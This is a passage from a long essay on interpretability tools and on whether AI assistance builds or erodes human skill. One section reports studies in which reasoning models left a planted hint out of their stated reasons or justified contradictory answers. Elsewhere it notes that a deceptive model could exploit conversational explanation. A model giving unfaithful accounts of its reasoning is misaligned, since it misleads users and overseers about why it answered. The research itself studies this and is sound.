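where λ sets how much each extra feature costs. This builds in a bet that the simplest description is the true one. If the customer really was asking politely for a refund, the SAE has misread the letter.

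Real SAEs have far longer lists of features. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, trained one with 40,960 features on a layer of ESM-2 that has 1,280 units. On average, about 46 features were active at each position in a protein.

The features come without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those inputs have in common. One label reported by MIT News describes proteins that carry ions or amino acids across a membrane. Engelbart wrote that people can grasp a concept more easily if it has an explicit "handle" in the form of a symbol. A feature's label could be such a handle if it is accurate.

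### Changing an activation

Steering means changing a model's activations while it is working. The simplest way is to add a multiple of one direction:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*.

If α is 5 and *d* is the delay feature, the letter's activation goes from (4, 6) to (7, 10), and the strength of "delay" goes from 5 to 10. The rest of the network then uses the new activation. Researchers can also clamp a feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value whatever the input. An SAE's description of an activation is usually incomplete, so they calculate the missing part before the change and add it back afterward.

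Steering can have side effects. In this example, it raised the first unit from 4 to 7. If a later layer uses that unit to measure "refund," the letter now also looks more like a refund request.

The font tool's bolding vector was a steering direction too, but someone had to think of boldness and choose examples of it, whereas an SAE finds directions without anyone naming a concept first. In 2024, a team at Anthropic that included Carter used this method to extract millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the team clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about other subjects and described itself as the bridge.

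The demonstration showed that a feature could have an accurate label and a strong effect on what the model wrote. But the team had chosen a striking case, and a user can also get a language model to write about a bridge by asking it to.

### Missing features and doubtful labels

Engineers who rely on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to monitor a model need to know whether it has missed any features, but nobody has a true list of a real model's features to check against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial data made from features they had chosen themselves. The SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features. Results on real activations could be better or worse, but researchers can't assume that an SAE has found every feature. Paulo and Belrose, whose work Jørgensen and Hansen cite, found that SAEs trained on the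 same data learn different features. Two designers who used SAEs to build control panels for the same model could therefore end up with different controls.

The usual way of scoring labels has problems too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models, probably because even a random network turns different words into different activations. A feature active only for the word "river" is easy to label correctly, but the label describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

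Low scores can mislead as well. In a common test, a language model describes a feature, and the description is scored on how well it predicts when the feature is active. According to *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this score reflects both how clear the feature is and how well the language model can describe it.

A label may also hold for some data and fail for others. Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained an SAE on Evo 2, a model of DNA, and matched many of its features to known biology. One seemed to mark prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on a new set of genomes. The label "prophage" was a good approximation, but a biologist who trusted it in every genome would have made mistakes. The feature was active in just the right places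 in some genomes, but in others it gave a noisy signal or marked the wrong regions. As a detector it scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model.

### Steering compared with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, using two of Google's smaller language models. Each model had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into its answers, such as baseball into a reply about cooking. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores extra weight. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero in any category gives 0.

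Prompting averaged 0.894 and SAE features 0.165. LoRA, which uses little compute to retrain a model on examples of the concept, averaged 0.615. The font tool's technique of subtracting one average from another scored 0.239, better than SAE features. It had the advantage of labeled examples for every concept, but using the same examples to choose the best SAE feature did not improve the SAE's score.

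With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features from one common type of SAE work only at a precisely tuned strength, and that otherwise the model repeats the same fragment of text. The paper introduces a new type whose features work across a wider range of strengths. Without that range, a slider would be frustrating to use, because moving it slightly too far would turn the text into nonsense.

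Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels were partly to blame, since the automatic labels they used often named particular words and missed broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this with human labels, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums whose members tag each question by topic. If a feature was active in most of the posts tagged "baseball" and in few others, they labeled it "baseball." They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

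With these features and labels, steering performed close to LoRA and brought in the intended concept almost as well as prompting did. Prompting still scored higher overall, and its results improved too, perhaps because the new labels were simpler.

Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that were easy to label, so their result does not show that the average feature works. A designer could make the same selection, though, since a control panel needs only features that work. They point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That makes the comparison a little unfair to SAEs as a scientific method, but someone who only wants a better paragraph will use whatever works. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

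SAEs have also disappointed as detectors. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried using an SAE to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. The SAE did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction from labeled examples. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority in 2025.

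*Position* (2025) replies that such tests use SAEs for the wrong job. In each test, the concept is named in advance, and a person who can name a concept can instead write a prompt or collect examples of it. The paper argues that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

The reply fits Carter and Nielsen's purpose well. They hoped that a model would one day identify the important principles it had learned and display them, which has little to do with matching a prompt on "baseball". But the reply also makes the test harder, because people have to recognize an unfamiliar concept as useful and then use it.

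### Sliders for writers

In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) ran a small test of this kind with people revising text. Their program has a language model write 30 drafts in response to a prompt, averages the activations for each draft, and, without an SAE, finds up to three directions in which the drafts differ most. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives the direction a name, such as "Formality" or "Urgency." The program shows each direction as a slider next to the text, much as SliderSpace had done for images.

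Sixteen people, most of whom used AI for writing every day, revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions. Before they saw the sliders, they wrote down what they wanted to change. They averaged 3.2 minutes per draft with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with typed instructions. All 16 found the sliders less mentally demanding, and they rated their own success about equally with both methods.

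All the participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One participant, who wanted the description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, chose a slider called "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it." The slider let the writer name and adjust a vague idea, which is close to what Engelbart meant by a handle.

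The sliders were imprecise. When Mallavarapu and Gu asked whether each one changed only what its label described, the median answer was 4.5 on a seven-point scale, barely above neutral. In an earlier evaluation of the same method, the two main directions matched only about 44 percent of the stylistic changes that people had asked for, so writers would still have to type their other requests or define their own sliders. Each new setting also took about 15 seconds to produce a draft, a long wait for a tool meant for exploring.

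Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that their study cannot separate the benefit of reading the model's activations from the benefit of having sliders at all. A language model could suggest "more formal," "more urgent" and "more vivid" as buttons, and writers might recognize what they wanted just as easily. Researchers would have to compare the two kinds of menu, have independent readers judge the finished texts, and give the writers a later task without sliders to see whether they now thought of "dissonance" by themselves.

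### Findings from scientific models

Scientists have a stronger reason to look inside a model, because some use models trained on data people cannot read unaided. A protein model may have learned patterns that no biologist has described.

Hou and colleagues looked for motifs, short patterns in a protein's sequence that have a particular function. The database they used lists only about 350. They took 270 of these and found the SAE feature that best matched each one. They measured the match by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen position inside the motif scores higher on the feature than one outside it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect match. Their SAE, which was also trained to give neighboring positions similar features, had a median of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE.

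More than 6,000 of their features were active in short, coherent stretches of protein, so most of these match no motif in the catalog. Some might be discoveries, but others are trivial, and about 400 features respond almost entirely to a single amino acid. Features that match known motifs show that the method works but teach biologists nothing new about proteins. Only an experiment can settle whether an unmatched feature is a discovery, because there is no known answer to check it against. Hou and colleagues also used some features to design more stable proteins, but evaluated those designs only by computer.

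*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of these features marked amino acids that nobody had previously connected with stability, which the paper calls "candidate" stabilizers. Experts had to work out by hand what each feature meant.

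What a model has learned also limits what inspection can reveal. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 29 and 59 percent of their features matched entries in biological databases, such as groups of genes that work together. But the features contained very little information about which genes control which others. Even with data from several tissues, Kendiukhov found the expected signs of control for only 5 of 48 proteins that switch genes on or off. A biologist could read such a model perfectly and still learn mostly which genes tend to be active together.

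One investigation got as far as testing its finding on a separate group of people. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, concerns Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Prima Mente had built a classifier on Pleiades that used loose fragments of DNA in blood to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, and Goodfire wanted to know how the classifier did this.

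Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, the chemical tags attached to DNA, so Goodfire expected methylation to matter most. Simple probes showed that the model recorded both methylation and the length of each fragment, but they didn't show which the classifier relied on. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the model's last layer and traced the classifier's decisions to the SAE's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

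Goodfire turned this into a hypothesis it could test without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the original group of 81 people and combined them in a simple formula. On 25 people from a different study, the formula had an AUROC of 0.78. The same procedure with measures of methylation reached only 0.55, close to guessing.

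With so few people, the true figure for fragment length could plausibly be from 0.56, which is nearly useless, to 0.95, which is excellent. The range for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps with this, so the test does not establish that length is the better signal. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect something other than the disease, such as a difference in how the data were collected. The features show what the classifier used, which may not be a sign of the disease.

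Even so, this case comes closer to cognitive transformation than the writers' sliders do. Researchers began with a model that gave a diagnosis and ended with a quantity that they understand, can measure in a blood sample, and can argue about with colleagues who have never used the model. They can also test whether fragment length fails in larger groups, and Goodfire wrote in January that such tests were under way.

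## Teaching people what a model knows

Goodfire could state its finding about Alzheimer's as a quantity, the length of DNA fragments, and test it without the model. Other knowledge is harder to put into a formula, or even a sentence. Chess coaches usually teach pupils to recognize the right moment for a sacrifice by setting puzzles on that theme. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach ideas from a chess program to some of the strongest players in the world.

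### Puzzles from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks further ahead along the promising moves. Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that guided AlphaZero's play but were missing from human chess.

They represented a concept as a vector in the network's activations, much like the feature directions that an SAE finds. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with an inferior line from the same search. They then looked for a vector *v* that scored the chosen line at least as high as the inferior one after every move:

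*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations for the chosen and inferior lines, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so they favored those with mostly zero entries.

Suppose the network had only three units. After the first move, the chosen line produces (5, 2, 4) and the inferior line (3, 2, 4). After the second, they produce (4, 6, 1) and (2, 7, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the chosen line higher both times, by 5 to 3 and 4 to 2. The vector (0, 1, 0) fails because it scores the lines equally after the first move, at 2, and the chosen line lower after the second, by 6 to 7.

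To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, Schut and colleagues used positions where a stronger and a slightly weaker version of the program disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. For a concept to pass, the student had to learn more from its positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

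The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector more accurately than those from grandmasters' games. This removed a further 27.1 percent, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts would survive both filters. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but grandmasters might know it and rarely get to play it.

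Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

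| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's play | Solved afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 later. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop farther, provoking Black to push a pawn at it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

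The experiment with the grandmasters had no control group, although Schut and colleagues had compared their AI student with one trained on random positions. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then taken the same final test. Without that comparison, the players may simply have learned to expect a strange answer. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious. With four players and about 12 puzzles each, differences in puzzle difficulty could also explain some of the gain. They call the result a proof of concept, and it is a promising one, because the players had to apply what they had seen to new positions.

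### What Go players learned by themselves

Professional Go players have also learned from superhuman programs, in much larger numbers and without anyone extracting concepts for them. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing one of its moves at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Strong programs of the same kind, including Leela and Leela Zero, became publicly available in 2017. Professionals studied with them but could not use them during matches, so any improvement in their play would have to come from what they had already learned.

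In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) measured the change over the first 30 moves of 24,973 games. Before the release of the Go program Leela, an average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move. Afterward the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5 percent.

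Shin and colleagues tested whether players had merely memorized the programs' moves by setting aside the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched the program's choice. The remaining moves had also improved. So had moves 21 to 50, although 99 percent of games had diverged from every previously recorded sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorized sequence would no longer have applied.

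Players' new moves also improved. Before the programs, the first move in a game that departed from every recorded sequence was about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward, the difference was less than 0.1 points. Together, these results make it unlikely that rote copying explains the whole change. They don't show whether players understood why their new moves were better or had only developed a feel for them.

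It is also uncertain how much of the improvement the programs caused. Players may have practiced more after the shock of AlphaGo's victory, and no group of professionals was clearly unaffected by the programs to compare with the others. Choi and colleagues found that players under 27 improved by 0.2 to 0.27 points more than older ones, perhaps because they used the programs more. But the researchers had no records of who used the programs, and younger players may learn faster from any source. Cheating can explain little of the change. One professional confessed to using a program in an online match in 2020, but the improvement had begun years earlier.

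The best evidence on the cause comes from Korea. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. The players barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when they could see only the moves it had played, but they improved markedly once Leela Zero and similar programs were available. Players who could not use the programs because of military service did not improve, though they may also have had less time to practice.

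Shin and colleagues conclude that players needed access to the AI's reasoning as well as its moves. "Reasoning" here means estimated chances of winning and likely continuations, since the programs gave no reasons in words. A simpler explanation is that players may have benefited from being able to test moves and positions of their own. They could study only the games AlphaGo had played, but they could give Leela Zero any position, try a different move and see how it would respond. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this kind of interaction to their chess lessons.

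### Knowing what to ask

A Go player always has an obvious question, where to play next, but someone using a language model has to come up with the question. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) describe the difficulty of getting from a vague goal to a prompt that will produce a good result, which they call the gulf of envisioning.

Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of a person who needs a toast for a friend's retirement party. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce something usable but generic. To get a better toast, the person has to work out what it should do, perhaps tease Taylor about golf without embarrassing anyone. The researchers call trouble with this step the capability gap. The person then has to word the request so that the model interprets it correctly (the instruction gap). Finally, they have to judge the draft,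 which is hard for someone who never formed a clear idea of what they wanted (the intentionality gap).

In conventional software such as a word processor, menus show what the program can do, and clicking "Bold" has a predictable result. A prompt box accepts any request but gives few hints about what to ask for. Trying a new prompt helps, but people tend to fixate on the first version and make small repairs to it. Subramonyam and colleagues propose tools that help people work out what they want, for example by asking who the audience is. They cite an early study of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who spent more time handling and rearranging the objects made more original drawings.

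The gulf of envisioning is a theory based on earlier research in psychology. It applies partly to human helpers too, since a speechwriter who had never met Taylor would also need more information. A chatbot that asks good questions could narrow the gulf, but it is wider for someone who wants to learn what a model knows. The person planning a toast has at least been to a retirement party, while a grandmaster who had never considered AlphaZero's bishop maneuver could not have asked for a lesson on it. Neither the players nor the researchers had a name for the maneuver.

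### New words for people and models

Under his Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, Engelbart would have seen the missing name as a handicap, since it left people without a word for thinking about the concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models need new shared words, or neologisms, because models divide up the world differently from people, even where the same word seems to fit both. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, offer some evidence of this difference. They found that the early layers of a grandmaster-level chess model encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent.

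On this view, a good new word is general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. A user could also combine it with ordinary language, such as by asking for an answer that is good in the model's sense "but short." A new word also discourages researchers from assuming they have found a familiar idea. If a model has something like a concept of sentiment, calling it "sentiment" hides how it differs from ours.

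Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can always describe a new concept at length with existing ones, because a long description is hard to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not easily form "houseboat."

Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. They then train only that embedding, using examples of responses that do and don't fit the word. Because the rest of the model doesn't change, the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

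In one test, Google's Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a number picked at random. Ten random guesses would have a 69 percent chance. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

That word conveys a human idea to the model. Hewitt and colleagues also tried to convey one of the model's ideas to people. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, they got effusive prose. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good," the model refused to give a recipe. A user could infer that Gemma rates refusals badly. The effect on the scores was small, though, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

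Later in 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked a model to explain such words itself (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*). They trained a newer version of Gemma on words for seven simple qualities, such as brevity, flattery and giving wrong answers. They then asked it what each word meant and put its description into a prompt in place of the word. A good description should change the model's answers the same way the word did.

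On average, the new words moved Gemma 92 percent of the way from its normal behavior to that of the training examples, and its own descriptions of those words moved it 83 percent of the way. But the description of a word that made Gemma use "like" very often moved it only 32 percent of the way.

Even a description that works can mislead a reader. Gemma described wrong answers as incomplete and incoherent, "like a digital shrug." Using this description in a prompt made its answers even more wrong than the training examples, but a person reading it would not learn that the answers are supposed to be incorrect. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack." When the researchers requested "a lack answer," Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt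 and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

"Lack" lets a person control the models' behavior but doesn't teach the person a concept, since nobody could guess from the word what it does. Engelbart wanted symbols that would help people think, but the tests so far measure only how well the new words control a model. Researchers could give the grandmasters' puzzles to two groups of strong players, name the concepts for only one group, and see which group does better on new positions.

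### Models as teachers

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study and the first paper on neologisms, proposed with several colleagues in 2025 that a model should teach people about itself in conversation. They called this agentic interpretability. The model would keep track of what the user already knows, choose explanations to suit, and check whether the user had understood them.

A model that teaches through conversation could help with the gulf of envisioning, because people would not have to think of the right question first. It might detect that a chess player always counts the value of the pieces before considering an attack, and offer positions in which that habit fails. Kim and colleagues concede that such conversations would give a less complete picture than examining the network directly. They also think the approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety checks, because a deceptive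 model could exploit it. The approach is also hard to test, because each student's answers change the lesson.

### When the explanation is not the cause

The main objection to learning from a model's explanations is that a fluent explanation may not describe the process that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes that process. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that new words do not solve this problem and judge a word by whether people can use it.

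In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The rest of the time, the models gave other reasons for the answer.

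Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and counted the pairs in which a model consistently gave contradictory answers and justified both. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. This test and those with planted hints measure different failures, so a model that rarely contradicts itself can still leave out what influenced its answer. Newer models have replaced all those tested, and their rates may differ.

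A model's explanation can teach a correct method even if the model didn't use that method itself. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and then carrying the 1. That isn't how the model had done the sum, but a pupil who followed the explanation would learn to add correctly.

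A pupil who learns a method of arithmetic from a model can check it on other sums without knowing how the model works. A mathematician can check a proof, and a chess player can try a plan against a strong opponent. It matters more that an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer when the lesson is about the model's own process, or when people can't check the answer any other way. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis because the model's stated reasons sound right needs those to be the reasons that produced it.

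Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, criticizes AI systems that "recommend and defend," which give a conclusion first and then explain it. He prefers tools that help people before they reach a conclusion, for instance by finding evidence for and against their own hypotheses. A doctor could then compare that evidence with the patient's records, however the tool selected it, though the tool might still leave out something important.

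Sound reasons can also give people too much confidence in the model. Suppose it takes an answer from a hint and then writes a valid derivation. A student who checks the derivation learns something true about the problem but may wrongly conclude that the model could have solved it without the hint.

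## Whether using AI makes a person more capable

After Go professionals studied with a program, they played better on their own. But most people use AI to get work done, and doing it well with a tool does not prove that they have learned anything. Researchers therefore distinguish aided ability, which is how well someone performs with the tool, from unaided ability, which is how well they perform without it.

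Engelbart's 1962 report suggests two standards for judging a tool. He credited amplified intelligence to the whole system of person, tools and methods, so by the first standard, a loss of unaided skill matters only if the system gets worse or the person often has to work without the tool. He also wanted people "to gain comprehension to suit [their] particular needs." A tool fails this second standard if it improves the answers while its user understands less.

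Jarrahi (2026), in *What Is Being Augmented by AI*, makes a similar distinction between augmenting a process and augmenting a human. AI augments a process when the work gets faster, cheaper or better, and augments a human when the person gains lasting knowledge, judgment and ability to act. Someone who accepts a chatbot's corrections to an email sends a better email but may not write the next one any better. They may learn from the corrections if they ask why a sentence changed and consider whether the reason suits the reader. Jarrahi worries that a process can improve while the person in it becomes "disaugmented" by giving up the practice that builds expertise. He doesn't think every email should be a writing lesson, or that people must preserve every skill they have.

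### Tests without the tool

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities in nearly 1,000 high school students in Türkiye. The students practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group used GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which had guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

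| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

The percentages are relative, so a student who would have scored 60 on the exam after practicing alone would score about 50 after practicing with GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used it as a "crutch." The chatbot's mistakes may have contributed, since KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that it solved only about half of the problems correctly. Current models would make far fewer mistakes, but students could still copy their answers.

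Working adults can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, while the others averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. On average, the assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either.

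The engineers who did well on the quiz after using the assistant tended to ask it about concepts or have it explain the code it wrote, whereas the low scorers mostly had it write or debug the code for them. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across education research in a Stanford review, the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). They collected 1,686 papers but judged that only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. They found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they had it produce their work, though neither use had consistent effects. Recent meta-analyses have praised AI in education, but Sawchuk reports in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (2026)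 that a new review found them fatally flawed.

One of the 52 papers, Barcaui (2025), shows how hard it is to tell what causes the harm. Barcaui had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation about AI, with either ChatGPT or ordinary study materials. The ChatGPT users did worse on a surprise test 45 days later, but they had also spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. They may have learned as much per hour and stopped sooner. That would be just as bad for a teacher, but the remedy might be more study time instead of less AI.

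Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect outside an experiment, in 3.2 million records from a mathematics platform that American schools and colleges use. Students could easily paste text problems into ChatGPT, but graph problems were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering a text problem correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. If they had answered 70 percent correctly before, that would mean about 64 percent afterward. The researchers could not see who had used ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another reason why the two kinds of problem would diverge then.

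Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result with 211 American undergraduates, who studied an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay about it. Students with AI knew more than those with traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who had mainly asked for explanations than among those who had mainly asked for drafts. Like the engineers, the students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is only suggestive. The evidence for the overall gain is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned who had AI. That gain shows that an ordinary chatbot need not harm learning.

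### Losing a skill

Students who rely on AI may fail to learn a skill, and professionals could lose one they already have. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors usually measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

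In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced such a system. They examined only procedures done without AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these procedures in the three months before the system arrived (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent in the three months after (145 of 648). That is a drop of 6 percentage points, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5.

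With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients, which was also below their earlier unaided rate. If the patients were comparable, the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, even with the AI's help, than they had previously been without it, and the change would fail both of Engelbart's standards.

However, the patients may not have been comparable. Nobody assigned them at random, and the season or the mix of patients could have changed. The study also had no centers without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might explain the decline. Workload is one possibility, because the number of colonoscopies rose sharply after the system arrived and tired doctors miss more.

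AI may also affect beginners differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. A system that marks growths a trainee has overlooked could plausibly teach the trainee what to look for. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could have changed the result.

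### Surveys and brain recordings

Surveys are weaker evidence about ability, because people judge their own learning badly. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work, and those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task. Confidence might make people careless, or people might trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought. A person who reports less effort may still have caught every important error.

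People can misjudge how much AI helps them learn. In an experiment in England by Kreijkes and colleagues, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages by taking notes, using a chatbot, or both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, yet pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it helped them more.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 55 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions, and 83 percent of them couldn't quote a line from their own essay, compared with 11 percent of the others. People who hand over part of a task should show less of the brain activity that goes with it, and people remember less of a text they didn't write, so these results don't establish the damage to the brain that news reports often described.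 Only a later test without the tool can show a lasting loss. The researchers had participants switch conditions in a final session, but only 18 people took part.

### Which designs preserve learning

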